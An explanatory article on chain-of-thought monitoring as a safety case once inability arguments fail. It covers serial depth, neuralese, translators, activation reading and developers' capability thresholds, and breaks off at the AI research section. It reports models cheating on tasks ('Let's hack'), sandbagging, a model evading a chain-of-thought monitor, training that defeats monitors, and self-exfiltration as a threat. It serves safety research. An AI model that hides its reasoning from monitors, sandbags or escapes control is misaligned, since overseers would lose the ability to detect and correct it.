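# Will reasoning models stay dominant once AI systems can no longer be called safe because they are incapable?

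## What are reasoning models and inability-based safety cases?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to do extra computation before it answers, usually by writing out intermediate steps. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular use. The simplest safety case is that the system is too weak to do great harm, but that argument stops working as models improve. One possible replacement is to read a reasoning model's intermediate steps and look for dangerous plans. This is possible only while the strongest systems reason in text, so how long they will keep doing so also matters for safety.

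### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones ("tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer"). The software turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists, using a mechanism called attention to draw in relevant information from earlier in the text. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the layers. A finished model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of these weights.

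A forward pass is one run of the text through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "I like to eat", for example, "bread" gets a fairly high probability and "rocks" a tiny one. The software then samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the 300 token probabilities, so training can make an answer more likely by raising the probability of each token.

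A forward pass has a fixed length, which limits what a model can work out in one pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Later passes can use what the layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from layer 20 is available only to layer 21 and above. The model can get information back to the lower layers only by writing it down, because a written token enters the next pass at the first layer. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers. If it answers at once, it does 28 layers of step-by-step work to produce the first token of its answer. If it writes 100 tokens of working first, it can chain together about 2,800 layers of work. Korbak and colleagues describe the written text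 as a form of working memory.

### From written steps to reasoning models

Researchers first got models to use this memory by showing them worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a model that was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The researchers put a solved problem about tennis balls before the question. When the solved problem gave only its answer, the model replied 27. When it spelled out the arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Intermediate text of this kind is called a chain of thought (CoT).

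A model prompted in this way is still imitating worked solutions that people wrote. Reasoning models are trained further, on their own attempts at problems. This training uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely and other outputs less likely. Developers of earlier chatbots mostly based the reward on human preferences. For reasoning models, they used tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems with known answers. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

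In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023. OpenAI introduced its o1 model to the public on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On that year's AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in America, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem and the longest thinking time available, o1 solved 74%. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used to answer each problem. Until then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers had made progress mainly through larger training runs, so this gave them a second way to improve results with computing power. The same report notes that reasoning systems sometimes fail by producing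 irrelevant or repetitive chains of thought.

OpenAI's announcement gave few details of the training and kept o1's raw chains of thought hidden from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental version, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary pretrained model. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward if the final answer was correct, which a simple rule or a set of software tests could establish, and a second reward if the reasoning sat between the right markers. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. The training program then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

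A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 attempts, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. If all 16 are correctly formatted and 4 have the right answer, each of the 4 gets an A of about +1.7 and each of the other 12 gets about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights so that tokens in attempts with a positive A become more probable and tokens in attempts with a negative A become less probable. Success is rarer on hard questions, so a correct answer to one gets a higher A and is reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to an easy question.

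Over 10,400 rounds of this training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek had not asked for longer ones. The model began to check its own results and try other approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning. Rewarding correct answers had produced this reasoning but had not made it fully readable, because the model also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. To make the released model, R1, easier to read, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly worse performance.

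### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Six industries in the United Kingdom already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for an advanced AI system. The developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period of use stays below some threshold, for example 0.1%. Since "will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, the developer first breaks it down into specific outcomes to rule out. One of these is the model's weights leaving the company's servers. If a model copied its own weights to a machine elsewhere, which researchers call self-exfiltration, it could keep running where its developer could not monitor it or switch it off.

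Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument holds that the model could not copy itself out in any realistic setting, even unmonitored and with plenty of computing power, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. A control argument holds that the model might manage it if left alone, but that the developer's safeguards, such as an isolated network or a second model that inspects every action, prevent it, as jail would stop the robber.

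In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could escape but claims that it will not try, like a robber who chooses not to steal. In a deference argument, the developer relies on another AI system's judgement that the model is safe, once that judgement is at least as reliable as a human expert's. In the analogy, the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety. Reading the chain of thought can support a control argument by catching a harmful plan before the model acts on it. It can also support a trustworthiness argument if testers search the model's reasoning for bad intentions before release and find none.

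Schulz (2025) points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that this order runs from easier to harder, and that a developer needs the next kind only once the system is too capable for an inability argument. Inability comes first because developers already know roughly how to test what a model can do. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists ways the model's weights could get out. Letting a model attempt these would be reckless, so the team devises proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan either. As a proxy for breaking into a laboratory's servers, Clymer and colleagues suggest having the model find flaws in a login system from a list of relevant information. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of the task to bring out any skill that ordinary prompting would miss.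 If the model still fails, even at easier versions, the developer has a margin of safety.

A control argument requires nearly all of this work again, plus evidence that the restrictions hold against a model looking for the best way around them. A trustworthiness argument is harder still, because a model waiting for a good moment to escape would behave well in tests. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness, and Clymer and colleagues expect that a convincing argument about advanced systems will require fundamental advances in research. A deference argument faces the same difficulty, because someone must first establish that the AI adviser is honest.

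Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to make, but it is still hard to establish. Repeated failures don't prove that a model can't do something, because the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Users may also build software around a released model that makes it more capable than it was when the red team tested it. Clymer and colleagues still rate the argument "strong" for the confidence it can give when the margin is wide, but "weak", their lowest rating, for how far it extends to more powerful systems. Their reason is that an AI able to do half of the economically valuable cognitive work in a large country could probably also support itself on the internet, so the argument weakens as AI systems become more useful.

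Schulz judged in October 2025 that developers had so far relied mostly on inability. In a typical example, the system card (safety report) for o3 and o4-mini, two successors of o1, OpenAI stated that neither model reached its "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. This is a brief inability argument based on tests in three areas, well short of the full case that Clymer and colleagues describe.

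### The period in question

Schulz asks whether reasoning models will stay dominant through the "critical period when inability safety cases become insufficient". This period begins when nobody can soundly argue any longer that the leading systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, even if a company continues to make that argument. It may begin at different times for different risks. A model might become able to help with a biological weapon well before it could copy itself off a guarded server, or the other way round.

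The period ends when there is a sound basis for safety that needs neither weak models nor readable reasoning. Reading the chain of thought doesn't count as that basis, because the period would then end as soon as the method worked, and there would be no need to ask how long it lasts. One possible basis is interpretability, the study of a network's internal numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer designs in which the model has to write out long reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight. Another possible basis is a sound argument for a model's trustworthiness that doesn't rely on its chain of thought. Developers had neither by September 2026, when Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough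 to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Will the leading AI systems be reasoning models throughout that period? This is a demanding condition, because a change of design halfway through would leave a gap even if reasoning models led at the start and the end. "Leading" refers to the systems that companies build and use. As Schulz notes, a stronger design might exist but go unused, because developers judged it too hard to make safe or because governments blocked it.

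Even if reasoning models stay dominant, their reasoning might not stay readable, and they might no longer need it to do dangerous things. A system that did all its extra computation in internal numbers would still count as a reasoning model, but it would produce no reasoning text.

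## Why does chain-of-thought monitoring depend on reasoning models?

Reading a system's chain of thought for dangerous plans, known as CoT monitoring, has an obvious weakness: the text may not be a true account of how the system reached its answer. Researchers have found models whose answers depended on something the CoT never mentioned, and others that wrote a justification after settling on an answer. Schulz accepts these findings and proposes a safety case that doesn't require a true account. The developer shows that the system can't cause a catastrophe without its CoT, and then that a monitor will notice if the system uses its CoT to work out how. In numbered steps, the argument goes:

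1. The system is so capable that nobody can soundly argue that it is unable to cause a particular catastrophe.
2. Without its CoT, the system could not cause that catastrophe.
3. If the system uses its CoT to work towards the catastrophe, the dangerous reasoning appears there in a form that a monitor can recognise.
4. The monitor does recognise it, early enough for the developer to step in.
5. The system is therefore unlikely to cause that catastrophe.
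6. This reasoning works only for a system that handles language, computes beyond a single forward pass, and leaves behind something that people can read or translate.
7. Developers can therefore rely on CoT monitoring only while the leading systems have those properties.

The argument covers one kind of catastrophe at a time. Schulz's worked example is a model copying its own weights off a guarded server. If a model could cause a catastrophe in another way that requires no written reasoning, the developer needs a separate argument to rule that out. Schulz also leaves the monitor's reliability mostly to existing research on control.

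The choice of monitor affects what kind of safety argument the developer is making. People can read chains of thought during testing before release, but a widely used system produces far too many for people to read, so another AI has to do it. If the reasoning became so advanced that only an AI could follow it, the developer would be making a deference argument, which relies on trusting that AI's judgement and is the hardest of the four kinds to make.

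### What the system has to be like

If any one of the three properties is missing, the argument fails, though not always at the same step. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, does a lot of computation before each move, but its inputs are board positions and its outputs are moves. It handles no language, so a monitor would have no sentences to read.

If a language system did everything in one forward pass, it wouldn't need a CoT for anything it could do. The developer has already conceded that the system might be able to cause the catastrophe. To show that it was harmless without a CoT, the developer would have to go back to arguing that it was incapable of doing so.

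A system might also compute at length but leave only numbers that nobody can translate into language. The developer could perhaps show in a test that the system was harmless with the extra computation switched off. But in real use that computation would be running, and the monitor would have no text to read.

The argument concerns reasoning models in particular partly because they are the strongest systems, though an ordinary chatbot that a user asks to think step by step also has all three properties. Korbak and colleagues give another reason. Developers train a chatbot's text, including any "reasoning" it writes, to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model's CoT usually isn't directly trained this way, so it can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

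### Why a long plan has to pass through text

The claim that a system is harmless without its CoT rests on a limit in the transformer design. Suppose a model with 100 layers processes 2,000 tokens of text. Through attention, layer 40 at one token can use what layer 39 computed at that token and all earlier ones. Passing a result to a later token therefore also moves it up a layer, and there are only 100 layers. The model does 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 layer computations, but at most 100 of them can form a chain in which each depends on the one before. The length of the longest such chain is the serial depth.

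As with GPT-J, the model can get past this limit by writing tokens, because each one re-enters at the first layer. If it writes 2,000 tokens and each builds on the last, the serial depth can reach 2,000 × 100 = 200,000. This is the maximum, since a model gains little from writing padding.

The number of steps 100 layers can perform depends on what counts as a step. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, counts five large operations in each of the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, or 470 per forward pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a much finer unit. They imagine rebuilding the network from operations that each take at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three rounds, because the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds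 the four results in pairs, then adds the last two. In general, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of such operations that contains nothing a person can interpret. Treating every token as interpretable, they calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest. The length of the text makes little difference to these limits. Doubling it adds only 20 steps in the largest model, because each sum that attention computes over the whole text needs one more round of addition.

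These limits would mean much less for a model that reasoned in its internal numbers and not in words, which is known as latent reasoning or "neuralese". In Coconut, an experimental design from Meta, the output of the last layer goes straight back to the first without becoming a token. If d is the opaque serial depth of one forward pass, then for n steps of reasoning:

- in text, the opaque serial depth stays at d;
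- in latent form, it is n × d.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, refines the measure. It gives the example of 1,000 Coconut steps, which would make the depth 1,000 times that of a single pass.

Complexity theory gives some support to the idea that limited depth prevents planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about choosing a series of actions when their outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve this problem in general, however much work it does in parallel. But results of this kind describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger. They don't show whether a particular theft or act of sabotage needs 50 layers of work or 5,000, so someone has to test it.

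### How little a token carries

Writing a token also discards most of what the model has computed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, calculates how much is kept. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A model's internal vector, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, might hold 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits. A 2,000-token CoT therefore carries about 33,000 bits back to the first layer, roughly a quarter of what a single vector could hold.

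For the same model with 100 layers, the two limits look like this:

| | Answers at once | 2,000 tokens of written reasoning | 2,000 steps of latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of layers | 100 | up to 200,000 | up to 200,000 |
| Longest chain with no text in between | 100 | 100 | up to 200,000 |
| Most information returned to the first layer per step | none | 16.6 bits | 128,000 bits |

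The model loses less than the ratio of about 7,700 between the last two figures suggests. The 128,000 bits are raw capacity, and much of what a vector holds may be of no use to the next step. *13 Arguments* raises the possibility that tokens already mark the distinctions that matter, and that discarding the rest lets the early layers specialise. Higher layers can also still use the transformer's earlier vectors through attention, so the bottleneck applies only to information returning to the bottom of the network.

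The narrow channel helps a monitor because a word is much easier to read than thousands of numbers, each of which may help represent many ideas at once. But a narrow channel isn't necessarily readable. Sheffield and colleagues discuss models that researchers have trained to reason in newly invented tokens with no link to human language. A person would learn nothing from reading these tokens, even though they carry as little information as words do. A tight limit on information might even lead a model to pack extra meaning into each word.

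A model's CoT is readable because the model learned to predict human writing, which tends to make it use words as people do. Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the claim that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its CoT as working memory and that people can, by default, understand it. The need for working memory follows from the network's design, but the readability is learned, so more reinforcement learning could erode it without any change to the design.

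### Testing a model without its chain of thought

Schulz suggests testing whether a model is harmless without its CoT by running the usual tests for dangerous capabilities while preventing written reasoning. Switching off the scratchpad isn't enough, because the model can still reason in its answer, which would make it look more capable without a CoT than it is. Testers can prevent this by allowing only a single letter, a few tokens or code without comments.

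Evaluators can also underrate what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Some models do better if they get meaningless filler tokens before answering, because the filler allows more parallel computation, although it doesn't add serial depth. Schulz therefore recommends supplying filler, and even training a copy of the model to use it well. Evaluators can also train a copy on questions and correct answers with the reasoning removed. If the copy still can't learn the task, the written steps were probably necessary. Schulz expects this kind of training to expose a model that had been failing on purpose, but that prediction still needs testing.

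The result also has to apply to the system as people use it. An AI agent writes code, files and messages and reads them back later, and each of these can return an intermediate result to the model's first layer, as a CoT does. A monitor that read only the official CoT would miss them, so the claim that the model is harmless "without its CoT" has to mean without any text that the monitor doesn't read.

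A more basic difficulty is that some harmful acts may not require much thought. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. They think many probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but that this becomes less likely as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. Escaping from a guarded server may take hundreds of dependent steps, while a system that already has the authority to approve a dangerous request can do so in one decision. How safe a model is without its CoT therefore depends partly on how much power its developer gives it.

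METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, raised a related objection in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, arguing that Anthropic's evaluations could in principle have missed a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning in Claude Opus 4. METR considered this unlikely because the model's capabilities were limited, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic's later *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists opaque reasoning first among the capabilities relevant to the model's risk, followed by secret keeping.

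### Why the chain of thought has to be necessary but not faithful

A CoT is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. Suppose someone leaves the answer key in the prompt of a multiple-choice test. The model copies the right letter, then writes a derivation without mentioning the key. This CoT is unfaithful, but the model could also have given the same letter without it.

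When a task has hundreds of steps, each using the result of the one before, a model that can't complete it in one pass has to write out the intermediate results, even if other parts of its text are incomplete or wrong. Schulz takes the distinction between CoT as computation and CoT as rationalisation from Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found that current models report their steps faithfully when they need the text to reach the answer.

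Schulz can therefore tolerate a good deal of unfaithfulness. A model may include irrelevant remarks or invent reasons for choices it made immediately. It may also do some reasoning silently, because the tests without a CoT already let it reason silently as much as it could. The safety case fails only if the model can do the reasoning needed to cause the catastrophe without the monitor noticing.

If a task is too long for one forward pass, some of the reasoning must appear in the chain of thought (CoT), but the incriminating part might not. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on a hard task the CoT might contain only benign-looking reasoning. For example, a software project could require a CoT because it takes thousands of steps, all of them innocent except for one harmful choice near the end that takes almost no thought and never has to be written down. As a commenter on *13 Arguments* observes,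 hidden thinking can continue through the whole length of a written trace as long as it stays shallow. So the developer has to show that the harmful part is too long for the model to do silently, which is a much stronger claim than that the model can't do the whole task without a CoT.

The developer must also show that the model couldn't disguise the reasoning it has to write out. Emmons and colleagues tested this by giving models more and more help in getting past a monitor. Instructions had some success, and enough direct training against the monitor defeated it completely. Schulz concludes that the standard should depend on how the model is used. If it is widely used, the developer should assume it will come across any help a prompt could give. If people read the CoT only during testing before release, the standard can be lower because they have some control over what the model has seen.

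Models also often think out loud when they don't need to, which Korbak and colleagues call propensity, as opposed to necessity. This has made monitoring useful in practice, since models caught cheating on tasks have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Such a remark is evidence of misbehaviour even if the model didn't have to write it, but its absence is evidence of good behaviour only if the model would have had to write it to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much necessity and propensity have each contributed to monitoring's success so far.

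### A reasoning model may leave nothing to read

Schulz says that the whole research agenda "hinges on this assumption" that reasoning models stay at the frontier. If a fundamentally different paradigm replaced them before AI became dangerous, CoT monitoring would be irrelevant and safety work would have to change course. But Schulz defines reasoning models broadly and deliberately includes Coconut, which Quanta Magazine (2025) describes as avoiding the step where a model's hidden state becomes one of a limited set of tokens. Schulz also names Coconut as an example of neuralese. Every leading system could therefore meet Schulz's definition of a reasoning model without reasoning in words.

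Schulz's paper defines reasoning models in two ways. In the main argument, the system's computation must leave something that people can interpret as language, "either directly or through translation". The version written for a set of prediction markets requires only that the extra computation leave some artifact, such as a list of neuralese activations (the numbers inside the network). It doesn't require that anyone be able to translate them, so by this definition reasoning models could remain dominant for years after the safety case had failed.

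CoT monitoring could also outlast reasoning models, since a new paradigm would make it irrelevant only by removing the text or the need for that text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider models that produce a whole passage at once and then revise it in several rounds. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, and people can interpret those tokens, the opaque serial depth is still that of a single pass. The drafts may not explain the model's reasoning as well as a CoT does, however, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues doubt that opaque serial depth captures this.

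### Translating latent reasoning

If the leading systems did stop reasoning in words, developers might try to translate what replaced them. Coconut offers a simple way to start, because it can switch between latent steps and ordinary text. Making it write at chosen moments gives some idea of what it was working on. Schulz also proposes a separate translator, which would need three models:

1. The reasoning model answers a question, leaving behind its unreadable reasoning.
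2. The translator, which starts as a copy of the reasoning model, receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, and writes an explanation in plain language.
3. An older version of the reasoning model, from before it could have learned any private code, scores the explanation. The score reflects how likely the older model would have been to write that explanation and then that answer.

Reinforcement learning would adjust only the translator, with a reward that amounts to:

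reward = log P(explanation, answer | question)

where P is the probability that the older model assigns. An explanation in code would score badly because the older model couldn't follow it. So would one that led to a different answer from the one the reasoning model gave.

Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The reward favours explanations that sound natural to the older model, so the translator might give a natural, innocent explanation for a harmless-looking answer that came from a dishonest plan. Schulz acknowledges that the score may not capture the model's actual reasoning. Because the translator is a copy of the reasoning model, it might also share any inclination to conceal things. Starting from the older model would reduce that risk, but the translator would then know less about the code. Schulz suggests first teaching a model a simple word-substitution code and checking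 whether the translator can undo it, then moving on to harder codes.

### Reading activations

Other researchers try to read a network's activations directly. A natural language autoencoder does this with two language models. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In the version that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) sets out, training minimises the average of

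‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V writes the description and R rebuilds the activation from it. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the original ones, the description must have carried a lot of what was there. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares this method with two others: training a copy of the model to answer questions about its activations, and the "logit lens", which matches an activation to words in the model's vocabulary. All three produce text, so an ordinary text monitor could read their output.

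The descriptions can be informative and still be wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that, in tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions were readable and useful but made false claims about the text the model had been given, and training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased the number of unsupported details. Chen then changed the training so that each description had to account for a range of possible activations instead of a single one. This kept the gains and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

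Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on tasks closer to monitoring, such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model or whether the model had silently made something up. They improved the results by using several layers and positions at once, and reduced the number of false claims. Every score rose early in training, but some could fall with longer training.

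When a model reasons in text, the monitor reads the same tokens that go back into the model's first layer. Tools that describe activations lack this advantage, and making them more accurate can't fully provide it. The model keeps using the activation itself, including whatever the description left out.

Making the model use the description wouldn't necessarily help with monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a system that turns its final activation into a long block of text after each step, rebuilds the activation from that text, and continues. If training had made the text a near-perfect store of the activation, the system would work just as if the activation were fed straight back in, and the ordinary meaning of the words could be unrelated to the activation they encode.

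The best evidence for reading latent states comes from DiffusionGemma, an open Google DeepMind model that refines its text over several rounds and passes internal numbers along with the tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary CoT, but cautions that a latent model with a different design, or one trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes, might be much more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues expect techniques for reading latent states to work less well on larger models and think they are unlikely to replace CoT completely. DiffusionGemma shows that a partly latent model can be transparent, but the models that matter most for safety would be larger and would have had more reinforcement learning on outcomes.

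### Watching what the system does

The other fallback is to monitor the system's actions. This works for any design because the developer can inspect every command, file and network request, however the system arrived at them. Companies already do this. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers monitoring for security and of proposed code changes, and has a section on the model's limited opaque reasoning.

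A monitor that sees only a model's actions has less evidence than one that also reads its chain of thought (CoT). A deliberate flaw in a program can look exactly like an accidental one, and a harmful plan may consist of steps that are each harmless. Korbak and colleagues argue that a CoT monitor can catch more because models often state their intentions, and that a CoT can reveal a model's goals before it has done anything wrong. A developer who lost readable reasoning could still make a control argument based on isolation, approvals and the inspection of actions, but would probably have to restrict the system more heavily. The trustworthiness argument would be weakened more, because testers would have only the model's good behaviour as evidence and no readable reasoning to check it against.

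## When do inability-based safety cases stop being enough?

An inability case can lapse well before anyone shows that a model is dangerous. The developer has to rule the capability out, so the argument is over once the evidence becomes too ambiguous for that. This has happened at different times for different risks:

| Risk | The developer ruled it out for | The developer stopped ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
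| Helping people with basic scientific training make biological and similar weapons | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | May 2025, for Claude Opus 4 |
| Attacking well-protected computer systems unaided | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026, for GPT-6 Astra |
| Greatly speeding up AI research | Models of July 2026 (Anthropic) | 10 November 2026, on the basis of a forecast |
| Scheming against the developer | Models of May 2025 (Google DeepMind) | No clear date |

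Each row is one company's judgement, based on a threshold the company set itself. Another developer might have set a different threshold or interpreted the same evidence differently.

### How the tests fail

To rule out a capability, a developer chooses tests, sets a worrying score for each, and checks that the model stays below it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released on 3 September 2026, describes several such tests in biology. In one, the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of scores from 12 PhD scientists who answered the same questions, and Astra scored 48.4%.

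After that result, OpenAI can't use the test to argue that Astra couldn't help someone make a weapon, although the result doesn't prove that it could. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, the test is saturated and also no longer shows how much stronger each new model is. OpenAI thinks two of the four biology tests it uses at this level may be saturated, and it has already retired two older cybersecurity tests for the same reason.

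A low score can also understate what a model can do. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra got 63% right, below the threshold of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of them. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to estimate the most the model might be able to do, which raised Astra's score to 90%. Other scores may be too high. Astra got full marks on a public hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspects that it remembered some of the flaws from its training data.

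A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading their chain of thought still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags by choice. But the result weakens any inability claim that depends on a low score, including the ones OpenAI still makes.

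### Biology

Anthropic's safety policy defines increasingly strict protections called AI Safety Levels, and until May 2025 all the company's models were on level 2. The company has to move up to level 3 when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below one. The second condition applied to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with level 3 protections while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

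The case for caution was fairly strong. In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 at some proxy tasks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the outside experts who tested it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic also observed that a model's status takes longer to determine as it approaches a threshold, so testing is slowest when the result matters most. The company later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons. May 2025 is therefore when Anthropic could no longer rely on an inability argument, though the capability itself may have arrived then or later.

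OpenAI went through the same change within a few months. In spring 2025, it placed o3 and o4-mini below its "High" threshold for biology. In June, it announced that its models were approaching the threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. GPT-5 followed in August, with output monitors that can withhold or interrupt an answer containing harmful biological or chemical information. Schulz cites these monitors as another sign that inability-based safety cases were ceasing to be enough.

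In biology, OpenAI still relies on inability arguments, but for a higher level of danger. Its High threshold covers models that can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Its Critical threshold covers models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or that can do all the engineering without people. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that Astra was still below Critical because it did not reach the threshold on any of the four relevant tests. On one test, predicting how mutations change what a protein does, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. But OpenAI found it difficult to say what score would be worrying. It set provisional thresholds for the three newest tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the remaining inability claim depends on how good those estimates are.

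### Cybersecurity

Cyber capabilities were improving quickly well before OpenAI's announcement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures them by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for leading models. By February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. That change raises the implied growth from just under threefold a year to nearly sixfold.

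In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is much more demanding than its High threshold. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be High but not Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test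 results. OpenAI paused any internal use of Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring the model's chain of thought during training and testing as well as in use.

By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's experts had asked the model to break into widely used, hardened software, and supervised it without contributing any ideas. Astra succeeded against both targets that OpenAI describes. This is much firmer evidence than Anthropic had about Opus 4, because OpenAI showed that its model had a capability, while Anthropic just couldn't rule one out.

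Astra may still be unable to attack the best-protected systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before its release, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI also called its own targets hardened, so whether a model is "unable" to attack well-protected systems depends partly on what the tester counts as well protected.

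AISI's next result, on a much harder network called Zero Energy, weakened that argument. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, which Sol had never done. The test was limited because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". AISI announced the Zero Energy result less than eight months after the first success on the weakly defended network.

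### AI research

Developers track whether an AI can speed up AI research because this ability, though not catastrophic in itself, would bring the other dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

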